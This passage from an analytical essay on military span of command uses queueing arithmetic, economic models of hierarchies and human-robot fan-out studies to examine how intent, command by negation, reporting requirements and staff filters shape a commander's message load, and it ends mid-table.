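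The command posts failed in a different way. Their staff were not flying the drone and had more than three hours to question whether the convoy was a threat, but McHale found that they did not give the ground commander the analysis he needed. The commander depended on the crew's spoken descriptions, so he received a few confident reports that were easy to absorb but wrong.

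## Commanding with fewer messages: shared procedures, intent and experience

Many reports are requests for instructions. A company commander who finds his bridge blown up calls the battalion to ask whether he should wait for engineers, look for a ford or take another road. If he already knew what the crossing was meant to achieve, he might not have to ask.

Suppose each subordinate sends six reports an hour. Two request a decision and take the commander two minutes each, and the other four give information and take him half a minute each. Each subordinate then takes up six minutes of the commander's hour, so a commander who keeps his utilisation at or below 60 per cent can direct up to six subordinates. These times are made up, but they are useful for comparing the ways a commander can reduce his load without a faster radio or shorter forms.

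### Orders that state the purpose

A mission order gives a subordinate a result to achieve and leaves the method to him. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), builds such orders around the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and what the situation should look like at the end. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, so they can still act sensibly when the plan fails and they can't reach their commander.

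The manual's example is a letter that Ulysses S. Grant sent to William T. Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant asked Sherman to break up Johnston's army and get as far into enemy country as he could, and left him free to decide how. Sherman answered six days later with a detailed plan. He added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, a task Grant had not spelled out. Like a read-back on the radio, the reply showed Grant that Sherman had understood him, but it repeated the purpose of the order instead of its words.

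Subordinates who know the commander's intent can act without asking for new instructions. If those in the example settle three out of four requests themselves and just report what they did, each takes up 3.75 minutes an hour instead of six, and the commander can direct nine of them. He still receives six reports an hour from each, but his subordinates now make most of the decisions. Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century chief of the Prussian general staff, also favored leaving subordinates alone because he thought a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's tasks until he can no longer do them all.

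This works only if subordinates understand the purpose as the commander does, and an experiment with four American combat battalions suggests they often don't. Each battalion commander wrote an order, and his four company commanders planned from it for a week. The researchers then gave everyone two new situations. In one, the enemy had blocked the company's task, but the company could still serve the battalion's purpose. In the other, the company had finished early and its commander had to choose what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that the choices matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. The researchers thought three of these matched only by luck and three others differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted, which leaves 11 matches.

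Company commanders whose choices didn't match had generally not referred back to the statement of intent. Some waited for more information, and some disagreed with their superior about what a term such as "delay" meant. The experiment was small, and a different choice may have been reasonable. The researchers also designed the situations to upset the plan, but commanders write statements of intent for exactly such situations.

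Misunderstandings can use up the time saved by sharing intent. If the commander in the example needs five minutes to correct each bad decision, the saving disappears once his subordinates misjudge 30 per cent of the requests they settle themselves. If they misjudged 50 per cent, he could direct only four subordinates, fewer than if they had asked him every time.

Subordinates who understand the purpose can still get in each other's way. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave a commander 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal and told him to report his advances but not to ask for more men or vehicles. At one point a brigade stood and watched while two others fought for an objective. The brigade commanders had not coordinated their movements, and Dayan had left himself almost no way to coordinate them. The U.S. Army advises tighter control when several units must act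 at the same moment, as in river crossings and helicopter landings, and looser control for a pursuit.

Statements of intent tend to run long. In one collection of 97 American examples, the shortest had 21 words and the longest 484, which would take more than three minutes to read aloud. The long ones tend to specify each unit's task, so any change in the plan produces questions again. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend also admits that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere" because their superiors don't do what the manuals recommend. A subordinate who expects his superior to punish an honest mistake will probably keep asking for permission, whatever the order allows.

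### Command by negation

Under command by negation, a subordinate announces a planned action and carries it out unless the superior objects. US Navy officers mark such a message "UNODIR", short for "unless otherwise directed". This saves the superior from working out an answer and the subordinate from waiting for one.

The navy applies this method through an arrangement called the composite warfare commander. The officer in charge of a group of warships assigns the fight against aircraft, submarines and surface ships to separate subordinates, each of whom can give orders to ships and aircraft across the group. He watches what they do and intervenes selectively. Captain P. J. Doerr defended the arrangement in *CWC Revisited* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1986), arguing that no one person could keep detailed control in a war with the Soviet Union, however good his staff and computers. Doerr expected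 such a war to spread one commander's forces over most of the Norwegian Sea and to leave that commander tens of minutes for a decision.

In the example, suppose the commander needs half a minute to check an announcement and spends another two minutes on the one in ten he objects to. Each subordinate then takes up 3.4 minutes an hour, and the commander can direct ten subordinates instead of six.

However, the commander can only stop a bad plan if he reads about it in time. With eight subordinates in the earlier queueing example, 29 per cent of reports waited more than five minutes, so subordinates who acted five minutes after each announcement would carry out that share of their plans before he had looked at them. With nine subordinates, the share would be 55 per cent. When subordinates need approval, they notice that the commander has fallen behind because they are waiting for him. Under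 command by negation, they go ahead unchecked and can't tell whether he agrees, is busy or never received the message.

Doerr expected ships to make their opening moves almost silently, from plans written in advance. Once they began to suffer losses, however, message traffic would rise because commanders would have to exchange situation reports, move resources and plan the next engagement. He also conceded that in small groups the arrangement often meant too much organisation and delegation. Many officers thought that any good commander could handle a carrier and five escorts with his own staff. Pacific exercises in 1981, 1983 and 1985 supported the doctrine, as far as Doerr could judge from the exercise reports, but he admitted that the navy had rarely tried it in realistic conditions. He was also not a neutral judge, because he had commanded under the system.

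Better communications can undermine the method by making it easy to interfere. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* blames technology for moving decisions above the level where they belong. When senior officers step into tactical matters, their subordinates become resentful and dependent, and dependent subordinates presumably ask more questions. The navy had a similar experience with written orders. It borrowed a very short form of order from the Royal Navy to relieve ships of paperwork, but Doerr writes that when communications capacity grew, the messages could be almost any length again.

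### A list of what the commander needs to know

Intent and command by negation mainly reduce requests. To limit reports, the American armed forces use a list called the commander's critical information requirements. One part covers the enemy and the surroundings, and the other covers the commander's own forces. Each item should bear on a decision he expects to make. For example, if he may have to send his reserve to either of two bridges, he needs to know at once when one of them falls, but the fuel report can go to his staff.

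If the list cuts the information reports that reach him from four an hour to one, each subordinate in the example takes up 4.5 minutes and he can direct eight. Someone else has to read the other three reports unless subordinates stop sending them.

A list can also increase reporting. The Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), written by trainers who observe American headquarters, warns senior commanders about listing items that belong to decisions they have delegated. If a general lets his brigades decide when to use their reserves but still wants a report each time, he adds traffic and slows them down. The paper also distinguishes the list from "wake-up criteria", the events for which a staff should wake the commander. These are often local matters that don't affect his main decisions, and they tempt him to take over his subordinates' work.

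Lists also go out of date. Salerno (2025), in *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making*, describes this happening in a large exercise to the US 1st Armored Division, on whose staff he served. The division had planned to win by speed, and its list of facts about its own forces reflected that plan. A difficult river crossing then slowed it down, which gave the enemy time to set up air defences and long-range artillery. The division switched to attacking the air defences with artillery so that its helicopters could destroy the enemy's guns. The ground brigades could then advance far enough for the rocket launchers to move forward and start again.

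Each step now depended on the one before it, but nobody revised the list until a review halfway through the exercise. By then the division had crossed both rivers, and the old list left what Salerno calls a blind spot. The staff wrote a new list by asking what could break the sequence, and gave more weight to the artillery and the helicopters. Salerno thinks continual revision would have drawn attention earlier to forward refuelling points, which determined how long the helicopters could stay over the battle.

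He reports no decision that went wrong because of the old list, so the case shows a risk more than a measured harm. The risk may be common, though. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO*, staffs in several recent exercises often failed to meet the information requirements behind their commanders' decisions.

Exception reporting fails when nobody thought to list the important fact. It is also hard to combine with command by negation, because a commander has to know the surrounding situation to spot a bad plan, and some of that knowledge comes from the routine reports he would no longer receive. If the commander in the example used both methods, each subordinate would take up only 1.9 minutes an hour and he could direct 18, but he would be checking 36 announcements an hour while knowing much less about the battle.

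### Standing procedures

A standing procedure settles a recurring question once. It may specify which vehicle gives way at a crossroads, or where a platoon goes if it loses radio contact. Nobody then has to ask or include the answer in an order. The U.S. Army tells commanders never to repeat standing procedures in their mission orders. Procedures also work when units can't transmit at all, so Doerr wanted responses worked out in advance for the period when ships would restrict their radio and radar.

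People have to learn procedures before the procedures can save any messages. In a humorous scene from an article printed alongside Doerr's, Commander George Galdorisi describes a squadron commander who is about to take charge of antisubmarine warfare and asks for the relevant manuals. His staff bring a dozen on different classes of ship and half a dozen on aircraft, then add memos, notes and lessons learned. The navy was rewriting its manuals to deal with this problem. The U.S. Naval Institute article explains that the navy gave the manuals for different warfare commanders the same order of chapters because a staff might direct antisubmarine warfare one week and the fight against surface ships the next.

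Procedures help less when units from different organisations work together. Two of the officers whom Ford and colleagues interviewed complained that units attached to them did not know their procedures, and others were unsure when their responsibility for attached units began. Units have to ask questions to fill such gaps. Procedures can also stop people from reacting to new events. In the experiment on intent, some company commanders kept to their assigned tasks even when an event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield endangered the whole battalion's plan.

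### Tasks that rarely touch

A commander can also reduce coordination traffic by dividing the work so that his subordinates rarely need to coordinate with one another, as Galbraith recommended. In the earlier example with coordination traffic, six subordinates sent 36 reports an hour and another 15 messages about one another, which kept the commander busy 85 per cent of the time. If he splits them into two groups of three that never need to coordinate with each other, the 15 messages fall to six. He is then busy 70 per cent of the time, and the average wait falls from 5.7 minutes to 2.3.

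The retailer Sears, Roebuck went much further. Rogers describes a department in which 100 buyers reported to one manager with four assistants. That was really about 20 buyers to each supervisor, still several times the five or six that Urwick allowed where subordinates' work interlocks. Each buyer handled his own goods, and his work did not overlap with the others'. If Sears had chosen and trained the buyers well, a supervisor only had to make sure that they met its standards.

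Military units are harder to separate because they share roads, airspace and equipment. Most ships can do several jobs, although Doerr thought a fleet divided fairly neatly by function, with cruisers and fighters used to fight aircraft, for example, and frigates and patrol aircraft to fight submarines. In another of Galdorisi's scenes, two warfare commanders argue over who will "own" the same class of destroyer, while a third wants to park electronic equipment on the deck where its helicopter should land. Someone above them has to settle such disputes, so dividing tasks while commanders still share resources only changes what the messages are about. Doerr expected this problem to be manageable in war, when more ships would have a single job than in peacetime exercises.

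Separate tasks can also come to depend on each other. Two companies in separate valleys need no coordination until the enemy crosses the ridge between them, and by then they may share neither a plan nor a radio net.

### How much the number of subordinates matters

None of these methods changes the number of subordinates. If they matter as much as the load formula implies, commanders with equal spans should differ widely in how hard they find command. According to Rogers, the aerospace company Lockheed applied a similar idea in a review of its own management, scoring middle managers' jobs on six factors: the similarity of subordinates' work, the distance between subordinates, the complexity of their work, the direction they needed, and the coordination and planning the manager's job required. Managers with the highest scores were to have four or five subordinates, and those with the lowest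 eight to eleven. Having an assistant lowered a manager's score. Lockheed's analysts set the points by judgement and by testing them against existing jobs, so the scale reflects what seemed to work at Lockheed. The company made only limited use of the scale, but spans widened wherever it did.

The best military evidence is a 1993–1995 study by Ford and colleagues for the US Army Research Institute. Eleven of their 55 officers, nearly all of them generals, discussed operations such as the invasion of Panama and the relief work after Hurricane Andrew. None of the eleven called the number of subordinate units a problem. The other 44, who ranged from company to corps level, each chose one combat mission and rated the seven factors for it, from −3 (much harder) to +3 (much easier). Forty-one of these missions took place in training exercises and two in the 1991 Gulf War. The average ratings exclude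 three corps officers.

| Factor | All | Division | Brigade | Battalion | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit continuity | +1.88 | +1.90 | +1.79 | +1.89 | +2.00 |
| Individual characteristics | +1.68 | +1.80 | +2.00 | +1.56 | +1.13 |
| Technology | +1.27 | +1.50 | +1.14 | +1.44 | +1.00 |
| Organisational structure | +0.83 | +1.20 | +1.00 | +0.11 | +0.88 |
| Task characteristics | −0.27 | +1.40 | −0.79 | −1.00 | −0.63 |
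| External organisations | −0.51 | −0.40 | −0.71 | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| Complexity of environment | −1.68 | −0.90 | −1.79 | −2.67 | −1.38 |

Unit continuity, meaning that people have worked together before and know the same procedures, helped most. Of 19 commanders who discussed their experience with their own staff and subordinates, 15 said it had made command easier, and 15 officers said the same of stable procedures. Having able subordinates helped second most. Above company level, 18 officers said the quality of the commanders under them had made command easier, and three said it had made it harder. Both factors should lower the report rate, since experienced people who know their commander have less to ask him.

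The experiment on intent raises a doubt about this. Its company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not appear to match their superior's intent any better. Sixteen people are too few to settle the matter. The two results are compatible, because the interviews measured how easy command felt. Subordinates who have known their commander for a year may ask fewer questions because they understand him, or because they think they do, and his message traffic would look the same either way.

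Structure helped a little on average, which surprised Ford and colleagues because classical theory treats the number of subordinates as the main source of difficulty. But the rating also covers the type and make-up of the units and the organisation of the staff, so the officers' comments are more informative about numbers. Only one of the five brigade commanders complained about the number of units. Three artillery battalion commanders had five units each and no complaints, and one of three combined-arms battalion commanders felt slightly hindered by having nine.

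Supply, maintenance and medical commanders rated structure −0.50 on average, compared with +1.09 for combat officers and +1.67 for artillery officers. Two of three forward support battalion commanders, each responsible for 12 units, said that the number hindered them. So did the head of the corps support command, who had 12 battalions containing the equivalent of 59 companies.

A limit of about 12 subordinates does not explain every case. The commander of a medical company with only five platoons had trouble because he also had to evacuate casualties for other units in the area, while a brigade commander with eleven units did not complain. The load formula can produce this pattern. Eleven units that each send three one-minute reports an hour keep a commander busy 55 per cent of the time. Five platoons that each send six such reports an hour, plus fifteen minutes of requests from outside,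 keep him busy 75 per cent of the time. These rates are invented, and the study has no counts that would confirm them. However, the number of subordinates alone would wrongly suggest that the brigade commander had more trouble.

Technology had a good average rating at every level, but the comments were more mixed. Division officers liked their radios, field telephones, and computers for tracking units and intelligence. Brigade officers liked the communications but not the computers. Battalion officers disliked the unit-tracking system and were divided about the communications. A system that saves a division commander from asking a question may do so by making a battalion enter more data, and lower levels have fewer people to enter it. The equipment also took up space and needed generators that an enemy might detect. One officer missed being able to eavesdrop on other units' nets, which the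 new telephone system had made impossible.

Christ (1997), in *Span of Command and Control in US Army Organizations*, analysed the same interviews and found that the effect of a factor depended on both the level of command and the type of unit. A designer therefore can't apply +0.83 or −1.68 as a fixed correction to every headquarters. Some of the differences between levels may also come from the exercises. Nine of the ten division officers described exercises for headquarters, and four comments from that level mentioned how easily commanders could meet face to face. That may be one reason they rated the environment as a much smaller burden than battalion officers did.

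The bigger limitation is that the officers rated structures the army already had. The combat and artillery commanders who discussed their spans had between five and eleven units, so interviews with them could miss a strong effect that appears only with more units. Suppose each subordinate sends three one-minute reports an hour. The queueing formula gives an average wait of about 26 seconds per report with six subordinates and 73 seconds with eleven, which few commanders would complain about. The average wait is 19 minutes with 19 subordinates, and with 20 it keeps growing.

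The results therefore fit a model in which the report rate matters as much as the number of subordinates, but they aren't a test of it because nobody counted the reports. Ford and colleagues considered their sample too small for firm conclusions. They recommended that future interviewers ask commanders how often they had contact with each subordinate unit and what kind of contact it was.

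## Staffs and intermediate levels as filters

A commander who asks for only one information report in four still needs someone to read the other three. His staff, who work beside him, can act as this filter, as can subordinate commanders placed between him and the units that send the reports.

Suppose 1,024 units each send six reports an hour, and each report takes a minute to handle. One person would need 102 hours to handle an hour's reports. With a span of four throughout, the force needs five levels of superiors. Each superior receives 24 reports an hour, which take up 40 per cent of his time, and sends six upwards. The commander at the top also receives 24 reports an hour, one for every 256 that the units send.

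Intermediate commanders can reduce the traffic this much because they merge reports, such as four ammunition returns into one total, and settle disputes between their own subordinates. How many disputes they can settle depends on which units they command. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011), a survey of economic research, describes a 1980 model in which Jacques Crémer asked how a firm should group its production units into divisions. The best grouping makes the flow of goods between divisions as predictable as possible, which leaves the unpredictable exchanges inside a division. In military terms, two companies that share a bridge belong in the same battalion, so that the battalion commander can decide which crosses first without involving the brigade.

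A staff also has to notice what the commander should look at. *Perceptual Control and Human Data Fusion*, a theoretical discussion of command and military intelligence, estimates that a person can control about 100 things at any moment. Far more than that goes on in a large force, so junior commanders must control most of it themselves, and the commander needs help choosing his 100. The paper therefore ranks alerting him as the most important thing a staff can do. The figure of 100 is rough and doesn't translate into a span, but the point about alerts doesn't depend on it. Unlike an hourly summary, an alert takes up the commander's time only when something bears on his plan. The staff must know the plan to recognise such events.

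### What filters lose

Every filter sometimes drops a report that the commander needed. In the five-level example, a report passes through four filters on its way to the top. If each filter drops one important report in ten, only 66 per cent of important reports reach the commander.

Garicano and Prat describe a model by the economists Sah and Stiglitz that can be used to compare arrangements of filters. In the model, a firm screens projects with two evaluators, each of whom approves a given project with probability s. If the project must pass both in turn, its chance of acceptance is s². If the evaluators work separately and either can accept it, the chance is 2s − s².

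The same formulas apply to warnings. Suppose ten real warnings and 90 trivial reports come in each hour. A staff officer passes on 90 per cent of the warnings and 30 per cent of the trivial reports.

| Arrangement | Real warnings that arrive | Trivial reports that arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Two officers in succession | 8.1 | 8.1 | 16 |
| Two officers on separate routes | 9.9 | 45.9 | 56 |

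Adding a second officer in succession cuts the commander's reading by more than half but stops about one warning an hour from reaching him. With separate routes, almost all the warnings reach him, but he has to read more than three times as much as with two officers in succession.

These figures assume that the officers make mistakes independently. Garicano and Prat suggest that armies give officers the same long training because it makes them react alike, which helps when their actions must fit together. In a search, however, a team does better if its members make different mistakes. Two officers from the same school may well overlook the same warning, and the second route would then recover less than the figures in the table.

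A filter also changes the reports it passes on. In 1958 the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from evidence and passing on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient has less to read but can no longer judge how far to trust the conclusion.

Suppose three companies each check a stretch of road for mines. Each company commander is 80 per cent sure that his stretch is safe and reports it clear. The battalion staff combine the three reports into "route clear". If the three judgements are independent, the chance that the whole route is safe is only 51 per cent, yet the brigade commander reads a report worded as confidently as the originals. Adding "probably" would help a little, but the word covers a wide range of probabilities. It would also fit the 86 per cent chance that would result if each company commander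 had been 95 per cent sure.

Without the evidence, a superior may also count one event twice. If two patrols hear the same engines at night and each patrol's company reports tanks, the brigade could take the two reports as two groups of vehicles or as independent confirmation of one. The times and directions of the sounds would show that both patrols heard the same vehicles, but the companies left those details out of their reports.

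Reports of unusual events may lose the most in filtering. Garicano and Prat describe a model, developed with Crémer, of the shared vocabulary that colleagues use to describe problems. People can learn only so many words, and the receiver of a vague word needs time to work out what the sender meant. The best vocabulary therefore has precise words for common events and vague ones for rare events. The model assumes that a misunderstanding does equal harm whatever it concerns, but a commander may care most about an event his staff have no precise word for.

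A commander cannot avoid uncertainty absorption entirely, because reading all the evidence would restore the load that the filters removed. But he can ask for the evidence behind particular conclusions or send someone to look.

### The directed telescope

Van Creveld calls the second method the directed telescope. The commander sends a trusted officer to examine one part of his force and report to him directly. Griffin's *The Directed Telescope* (1985), a study for the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, traces the practice to Alexander the Great, whose young aides served as observers and couriers between widely separated columns.

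Napoleon used it most systematically. He relied on routine reports but often found them short of detail. They tended to leave out leadership and morale, or to describe them in a way that flattered the unit. He therefore kept a second system alongside his formal staff, made up of senior aides and six to thirteen lower-ranking officers. He ordered one aide, Lebrun, to visit a corps and report on its commander, infantry, artillery, supply trains, stores and hospitals, and on the rumours going round. He ordered another, General Bertrand, to check that the Guard was ready to cross the river at Worms, inspect the defences at Kassel and find out whether a surprise attack could take the fortress of Hanau.

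In the example of the two staff officers, an observer like Lebrun reports to the commander by a separate route. Because the commander chooses where to send him, this route carries an account of one corps rather than 56 reports an hour, and the account comes when the commander has reason to doubt what he has heard about that corps.

If one report in ten is misleading, a commander who checks reports at random needs to check 22 to have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one misleading report. He needs to check fewer if he knows where to look. Even rare visits may also lead subordinates to report more honestly, since they don't know which reports will be checked. But the commander has to listen to his observer, and a ten-minute conversation takes as much of his time as ten one-minute reports.

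The observer also absorbs uncertainty, because he reports his own conclusions about what he saw. Griffin therefore stresses the quality of Napoleon's aides, who had to tell vital information from trivial and understand the emperor's intent well enough to answer commanders' questions. Answering on the spot reduced the number of messages. But the aides often spoke in the emperor's name, so a corps commander's subordinates could receive guidance he knew nothing about. In Vietnam, the superiors in helicopters above the company commander showed how easily someone who observes events directly can start to control them.

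Griffin's evidence is too weak to support his claim that thousands of years of war have proven the method. He studied great commanders, who may have won for other reasons, and he chose his cases according to the material available at the army's staff college. The cases do show that Napoleon, who had a large formal staff, still thought he needed a way to bypass it.

### Wide spans and many levels

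Filtering also takes time. Wider spans reduce the number of levels a report must pass through but lengthen the queue at each level. The following calculation finds the span that gets a report to the top of a hypothetical army fastest.

Take 1,000 units and give every superior a span of m. One level of superiors connects m units, two levels connect m², and L levels connect m to the power L. Connecting all 1,000 therefore takes

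L = ln 1000/ln m

levels. If each subordinate uses a share a of his superior's time, the superior's utilisation is a·m. By the earlier queueing formula, a report with handling time h then spends h/(1 − a·m) at each level, including its wait. The total delay is

D = h·ln 1000/[ln m·(1 − a·m)].

If each subordinate sends six one-minute reports an hour, a is 0.1, and if each sends two, a is 1/30. The last column gives the approximate number of superiors, 999/(m − 1).

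| Span | Levels | Delay in minutes, a = 0.1 | Delay in minutes, a = 1/30 | Superiors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 500 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 333 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 250 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 200 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 16.6 | 4.5 | 143 |
| 9 | 3.1 | 31.4 | 4.5 | 125 |

The delay is shortest where ln m·(1 − a·m) is largest. Setting the derivative of that expression to zero gives (1 − a·m)/m = a·ln m, or

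a·m·(ln m + 1) = 1.

The solution is about 4 for a = 0.1 and about 9 for a = 1/30. It does not depend on the number of units, so a larger force needs more levels but the same span.

At the best span, superiors are busy only 41 per cent of the time when a is 0.1, and 31 per cent when it is 1/30. Filling the idle time of a commander with four subordinates, who might look underused, would lengthen the queue that every report from below has to join at every level. When a is 0.1, making the span too wide also adds more delay than making it too narrow. Going from four subordinates to three adds less than a minute, while going from four to eight doubles the delay. A span of six adds only 1.3 minutes compared with four and needs 133 fewer superiors, so the choice between four and six can be based on cost.

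The result assumes that reports arrive at random and that their handling times vary as in the simplest queue. It also assumes that every superior, whatever his span, sends up as many reports as he receives from one subordinate, so he passes on one report in eight if he has eight subordinates and one in four if he has four. The load per subordinate is assumed to be the same at every level, with no coordination traffic, and the number of levels need not be whole. The delay is for a report that reaches the top, and excludes the time an answer takes to come back down.

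The calculation also leaves out the loss of important reports, and including it would favour wider spans. A span of six needs three filters instead of four, so at the earlier loss rate 73 per cent of important reports arrive instead of 66 per cent. That advantage would shrink if having to discard more reports overall led the superiors to drop more of the important ones.

### Hierarchies as networks of processors

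Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as information processors of limited capacity. He judges a network by how many managers it needs and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision. The managers share a task whose parts they can do separately and then combine, such as adding figures or finding the largest.

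Garicano and Prat illustrate the choices with an example in which a brigade needs the total ammunition held by four battalions. A person takes a minute to read and add a battalion's figure or a colleague's subtotal.

| Arrangement | Time to the total | Total work | A new set can start every |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads all four figures | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Two people read two each, and one then reads the other's subtotal | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
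| Two people read two each, and a third reads both subtotals | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

Radner's analysis favours the two-person arrangement when delay matters most. The person at the top also reads raw figures, because otherwise he would be idle while his subordinate worked. In larger networks this produces lopsided hierarchies in which some people skip a level when they report. Commanders who read some original reports themselves may be saving time as well as checking their staff.

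*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) models an organisation whose members become faster by specialising in one kind of information but lose time absorbing one another's reports. When new sets of data keep arriving, the three-person arrangement becomes attractive because it can handle twice as many sets an hour as one person can, and it looks more like an ordinary hierarchy. People in the model delegate work only when they are overloaded. An earlier version of the paper (1992) adds that a firm can reduce its communication load by restricting access to some of its members. By contrast, all seventeen sub-chiefs of Hamilton's politician had direct access to him.

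In these models a summary loses nothing. Adding subtotals gives the same total as adding the original figures, and the largest of several local maximums is the overall maximum. Fuel and ammunition returns can be summarized this way, but judgements about the enemy's intentions can't. The models therefore leave out uncertainty absorption and probably make extra levels look better than they are.

An intermediate level can also make decisions on fresher information. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) models a central office that repeatedly divides a resource among n shops whose needs keep changing. Each addition or multiplication takes one period, and the office has as many people as it can use in parallel. A calculation for all the shops takes 4 + log₂ n periods, or ten for 64 shops, so every allocation relies on data ten periods old. If eight division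 offices each look after eight shops, a division needs only seven periods to allocate its share. The central office needs another seven to divide the resource among the divisions, using totals already seven periods old.

The extra level raises the age of the data behind the centre's decisions from ten periods to 14, but cuts the age of the data behind decisions within divisions to seven. This is a reason to let battalions make their own decisions even if the brigade commander has plenty of time. In Van Zandt's model, faster change also reduces the best size for the whole organisation if administrators have to be paid, because data lose their value sooner.

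The models differ on whether spans should vary between levels. *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2005) cites a 1979 finding by Keren and Levhari that spans should be equal at every level if only delay matters. The calculation for 1,000 units made that assumption. When wages also matter, Patacconi typically finds narrower spans near the top, as Hamilton recommended. Keren and Levhari argued that armies have more uniform spans than firms because armies care more about saving planning time than saving wages.

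Lederer's *Economics of Information Processing in Operations Organizations* presents a model closer to the span calculation, with the simplest kind of queue at every level. He finds wider spans near the top. Departments at each level can hire more staff, and extra staff reduce delay most where few departments share them. A larger staff can therefore support a wider span in his model, but only if it can do the work that would otherwise wait for the commander. He also finds that when delay becomes more costly, departments get more capacity and wider spans, and the hierarchy has fewer levels.

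### Passing up only the hard problems

In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, a hierarchy filters problems by difficulty. Subordinates learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a superior, who has learned to solve rarer ones. The superior sends any that remain unsolved to the next level. Teaching everyone everything would be wasteful because learning to solve a wider range of problems costs more.

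Suppose each subordinate meets 20 problems an hour, solves 16 and asks about four, and each question takes the superior three minutes. Each subordinate then uses 12 minutes of the superior's hour, so five subordinates would fill it. The superior hears of a fifth of the problems, and these are a misleading sample because he never sees the ones that went smoothly. He also misses any problem that a subordinate wrongly thought he had solved.

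If better communication halves the time a question takes, the superior could direct ten such subordinates. But asking now takes less time relative to learning, so the organisation may train subordinates less. If they can solve only 14 of the 20 problems, each asks six questions and takes nine minutes of the superior's time, so the superior can direct only six of them. These invented numbers illustrate why halving the handling time need not double the span. The load formula implies a doubling when the report rate stays fixed, but here each subordinate asks more questions.

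The models therefore predict different changes when a message takes less of someone's time.

| Model | Effect of cheaper communication |
|---|---|
| Span calculation for 1,000 units | Spans widen and levels disappear |
| Radner | More people share the work in parallel, and answers come sooner |
| Bolton and Dewatripont | More specialists can work together, but each superior also becomes overloaded later and has less need to delegate |
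| Garicano | Subordinates learn less and ask more, and spans widen |

Garicano's prediction is the most worrying for an army, because subordinates who rely on quick answers from above know less about what to do when an enemy jams the radio net. A firm with dependable telephones can accept that risk more easily than a battalion can.

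## One operator and many robots: measured limits

Researchers can give the same operator four robots one day and twelve the next, and record every command and every minute that a robot stands idle. Armies rarely run such experiments with commanders and their subordinates, and the interviews with officers did not include counts like these.

### Neglect time and interaction time

While a robot works alone, its operator can direct others. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, assume that a robot's performance declines once its operator turns away. They define neglect time as how long the robot can be left before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time as how long the operator then needs to bring it back up.

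A robot with neglect time NT and interaction time IT goes through a cycle of length NT + IT, and it needs the operator for IT of that. It therefore takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's attention. Fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can keep busy, is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, fan-out is ten. The earlier commander, whose subordinates each sent six one-minute reports an hour, could also direct at most ten, because each subordinate likewise took one minute in every ten. Halving the robot's interaction time to 30 seconds raises fan-out to 19.

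Neglect time is hard to measure because it depends on the task and the operator as well as the robot. More obstacles shorten it, and so does distrust, because people who doubt a robot step in early. Olsen and Wood (2004) first tried to measure it in *Fan-out* by placing simulated robots at random and timing them until they got stuck. The resulting times were too high because, as videotapes showed, people often redirected a robot before it reached a dead end or gave it only short trips they were sure it could manage.

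They switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out is then activity time divided by interaction time. The two formulas agree if the robot keeps working while the operator instructs it, as a car does while someone steers. If the robot stands still during instruction, like a factory robot during set-up, activity time equals neglect time and fan-out is one lower. In the example, nine robots work while the tenth receives instructions.

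### Robots that stop and wait

Many robots stop when they need instructions and make no more requests until they get them, so an overloaded operator has idle robots instead of an endlessly growing queue. If 15 of the robots in the example each made six requests an hour whether or not the operator had answered the earlier ones, as the load formula assumes subordinates do, they would send 90 requests an hour to an operator who can handle 60, and the backlog would grow by 30 every hour. Robots that wait for an answer make fewer requests as the operator falls behind. The table gives the averages if running times and interaction times vary as randomly as handling times did in the simple queue.

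| Robots | Running | With the operator | Waiting | Average wait, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The operator can restart at most one robot a minute, and each restart gives nine minutes of work, so no more than nine robots can be running on average. Going from 15 robots to 20 therefore adds almost no work and leaves about five more robots idle. Even with ten robots, the number that the formula gives, only 7.5 are running on average, because sometimes several stop at once and at other times the operator has none to restart.

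Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out by adding robots until the team's output stops rising. Alternatively, they suggest giving an operator far more robots than anyone could use and counting how many are active on average.

How much idling matters depends on the robot. A parked search robot only loses time. A drone that circles while it waits drains its battery, and an underwater vehicle that has surfaced for instructions may be in danger.

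### Races in a maze

Olsen and Wood used the second method. Eight people at a time, each with 18 robots and the same controls, raced to find ten hidden targets in a simulated maze. The simplest robots headed straight for the point the operator set and stopped at the first obstacle. A second type could bounce off obstacles but got trapped in dead ends, and a third planned a route around obstacles within range of its sensors. Olsen and Wood offered prizes because some of their earlier, paid participants had made little effort.

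| Robot | Active robots, dense maze | Activity time ÷ active robots | Active robots, sparser maze | Activity time ÷ active robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
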